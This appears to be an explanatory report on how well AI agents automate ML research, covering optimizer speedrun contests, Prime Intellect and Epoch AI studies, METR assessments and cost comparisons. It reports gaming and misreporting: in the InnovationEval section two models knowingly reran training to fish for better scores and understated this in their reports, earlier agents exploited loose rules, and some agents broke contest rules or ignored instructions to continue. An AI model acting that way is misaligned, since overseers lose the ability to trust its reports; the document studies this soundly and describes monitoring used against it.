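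Agents did less well when they had to match a longer stretch of human work. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, they recovered 9.3% of the progress that human contestants had made in five months. The agents had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight GPUs and no internet access. They used most of their compute to tune hyperparameters. Some discussed changes to the algorithm but tended not to implement them.

### The May 2026 runs

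Two agents did much better in May 2026, when Prime Intellect let them work for two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer, schedule, initialization and related settings. The contest counts training steps, so an optimizer is not penalized if its steps take longer. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, reached it in 2,950. The human baseline was 2,990. The two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours.

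The agents could read other contestants' submissions, and their best recipes depended on them. Both recipes used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published. Claude found Contra-Muon only because it had stopped working and fetched the latest submissions after a restart. Prime Intellect also tried requiring every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents produced many ideas under this rule, but none improved on the baseline.

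Some of their mistakes would be familiar to people who compare optimizers. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, which probably made them reject good methods. Codex stopped some runs before the final learning rate decay, when rankings can still change. Both agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had Claude prune its best recipe and retune some settings, the recipe improved by about 20 steps because some components had been making it worse.

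The work was also not fully autonomous. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress, but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or spending too long on one method. In its first run, Claude sat idle for about 22 hours after deciding it had finished, despite instructions to continue.

### Eighteen models without the internet

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 searches by 18 models on the same optimizer contest, with the human submissions removed and internet access cut off. Each search had eight H200 chips for up to about eight days. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, which people had by then cut to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 saved 564 steps, or 81.7% of that 690-step gap.

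| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in May. Its best run in August lasted only about a day, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the drop suggests that the earlier success depended a lot on human ideas.

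None of the models invented a fundamentally new method, and almost all found similar ideas, such as limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect attributes the differences in their results to how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one run, or mistook their own bugs for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful kind of normalization this way.

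The stronger models reran tests that gave borderline results and retried failed changes when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning Adam's β₂ under a later recipe. Kimi K3 deleted two components from its previous record after a new form of normalization made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each hurt alone but helped together.

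Noise was a large part of the problem. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, slightly under the official target of 3.28. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0013, the average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.00046, so the margin is about three standard deviations. A recipe whose true loss was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect also gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 searches, the agent measured the noise itself. In 42, it also discovered that GPUs give slightly different losses for the same recipe and seed. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller gains with the same compute by comparing two recipes on a shared seed.

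Some agents used mathematics to save GPU time. Kimi K3, for example, wrote a small program to find better constants for Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration. The usual constants left singular values between 0.68 and 1.13, while the new ones brought them all within 0.1% of 1, given enough numerical precision. In training, however, the loss was higher with the new constants (3.2890) than with the old ones (3.2868), so the agent revised its hypothesis. People had also derived AMSGrad mathematically and then been disappointed by its results.

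The ranking is only approximate. Two searches by the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three and continued the best. The ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Fable 5's lead is much larger and remained when the company compared models at equal time or equal numbers of experiments. Newer models may also have been trained on more recent optimizer papers, which would help them even without internet access.

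### What a 1% gain costs

In July 2026, researchers compared the cost of agents and people on the original speedrun, which measures time. They concluded that a 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. They then gave each of six models a budget of up to $10,000 to cover model usage and GPU time. The models started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March.

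Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, reported progress that disappeared when the researchers reran the models' code. The researchers also estimated the budget at which each model would achieve the same speedup as people. This break-even budget ranged from zero to $3,300 across the six models. For Opus 4.8 it was $3,300, at which either the model or people would achieve a speedup of about 1.3%. With a larger budget, people would achieve more than Opus 4.8, with an expected speedup of about 4% at $10,000.

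These estimates depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's break-even budget falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the budget rises to $14,400. The agents also ran many wasteful experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of most bills, while the estimate for people excludes their GPU costs. The test did not include Fable 5, which did far better than Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's study.

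The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' work and would have accepted about 70% of their ideas. The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's new data loader, which the agent wrote after timing the steps in its training logs. The maintainer rejected a change that froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, because it was too closely tailored to this target loss. Many of the acceptable changes were adjustments to settings, which would be less useful for other models.

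### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), leaves more of the work to agents than an optimizer contest, which specifies where to look for improvements. Agents must develop a new post-training method, which is then compared with a method from a recent paper they have not seen. The first comparison was with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong baseline and no internet access.

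On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved only 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods already available to the agent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the highest scores. Their transcripts showed that they knew this would have that effect. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report did not mention them. Both reports also overstated how original their methods were.

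GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorized the SDPO paper, scored highest by partly reimplementing the method, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them. The evidence comes from a single paper, and other methods may be easier or harder to rediscover.

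### Inside the AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of difficult programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. Agents that monitor training runs well may therefore still need people to write some of the related code.

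METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found a similar unevenness when it tested public models on skills that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving quickly where a program could check the answer but were weaker where success depended on judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

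The combined effect may already be large. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The speedup also doesn't show that research at the company is automated, since agents that write code and monitor runs can speed up people who still choose the experiments.

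### The argument from the historical record

If people could improve networks without reading the weights, an AI that can write code and run experiments should be able to do so too. Agents' results support this, as when Fable 5 cut hundreds of steps from a training recipe by editing code and comparing losses. Opaque weights therefore do not prevent an AI from improving the recipe for another network. These results do not show that AI can do everything people did, because people also had to come up with new ideas and judge which results would hold at a larger scale.

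The premise that past gains required no understanding of trained weights is also not quite right. One of the two contestants interviewed for the July cost comparison, who had set 18 speedrun records, usually began by looking through the validation text and the trained weights for anything odd, such as a weight that had gone to zero. One record, a 0.7% improvement, took about 20 hours of studying the text and how attention heads behaved. Noticing a zero doesn't require knowing what the weight represents, but studying attention heads is closer to interpretability. An agent could do the same, since it can write code to print or plot any weight in the networks it trains.

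The argument is perhaps strongest for data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has observed that many past improvements in pretraining data look like something an automated researcher could find by training models on different versions of the data and comparing their scores. Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb's filters in much the same way. If newer data improved small models more than newer recipes did, automating work on data alone could matter a great deal. The agents described here mostly worked with fixed data, so they have hardly tested this.

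### False gains

A loop that keeps every apparent improvement will also keep lucky runs. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from eight speedrun attempts by agents. Only 16% of the experiments that agents judged to be improvements had truly beaten the best result so far, but later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. So at least three quarters of them were false improvements that agents built on. Only 1% of the experiments that agents judged to be failures were real improvements.

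Better tests can prevent much of this. After agents in earlier tests exploited looser rules, Prime Intellect fixed the seeds, protected the verification code and required eight runs. A separate model checked the August searches for cheating every hour, and hundreds of its reports found none. Many of the agents also measured the noise without being told to. InnovationEval is less reassuring because its agents understood that their reruns were misleading and did them anyway. With a large model, a company might spend its budget on a gain before discovering that the gain is false.

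### Small tests and large models

Agents can run thousands of experiments only on small models, where they may miss gains that grow with compute. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from its contest would carry over to training real models. Human researchers have the same problem and deal with it by repeating promising tests at several model sizes and extrapolating, which agents can also do. Some discoveries from small-scale contests have carried over, most notably the Muon optimizer.

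The difficulty matters most for predictions that AI could improve rapidly on a fixed supply of chips. Forethought estimates that if each training run had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of that slower progress came from the switch to the transformer. This suggests that agents without growing compute budgets would find smaller efficiency gains than the historical trend implies.

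Forethought points out that the same evidence allows the opposite conclusion. If each increase in compute makes a different set of algorithms worthwhile, the gains available at past budgets are a poor guide to those at future ones. Automated researchers who started with much larger budgets might find many improvements that nobody could have noticed before. Large experiments would also make such gains easier to recognize. For example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much at today's scale that finding it would take little research taste.

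### The supply of new ideas

Agents have so far worked mainly with methods that people had already published. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents with different specialties shared their results and improved several recipes without human help, by combining and transferring known techniques. The paper reports that none of their changes was as structurally new as the transformer.

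Imported and adapted ideas produced most of the gains in the human speedrun, and a language model's rough estimates suggest that inventions took about eight times as many hours as imported ideas for each 1% gained. An agent that knows the literature and experiments carefully could therefore make substantial progress by recombining published techniques before it needed an original idea. But agents that only recombine would eventually run short of ideas.

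It is unclear whether the lack of novelty is a lasting limit. Prime Intellect could not tell whether it came from the models or from a contest that rewards small, quick gains. Models without internet access seemed slightly more creative than those that could search for papers, perhaps because they had fewer existing ideas to copy. Qu and Lu's outer loop found improvements by forcing a model away from its usual choices, which suggests the search procedure is partly responsible for the lack of novelty.

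### The cost of large experiments

In May, an average run took about 1.4 GPU-hours. The longest reinforcement learning run by Khatri and colleagues took about 100,000 GPU-hours. Ten thousand runs of that size would take a billion GPU-hours, or nearly 14 months on 100,000 GPUs. An AI that can think of experiments a hundred times faster than a person would still have to wait for them to finish.

This limits how much faster AI could do the work, but people have always faced the same limit, so it doesn't show that AI can't do it. Agents can reduce the number of runs by predicting which changes will work, but Ji and Ding found that this skill weakens late in a search, when the easy improvements are gone. Agents can also reduce the compute each run needs, and these savings accumulate. If agents halve the compute needed to reach a given loss, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the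 same quality.
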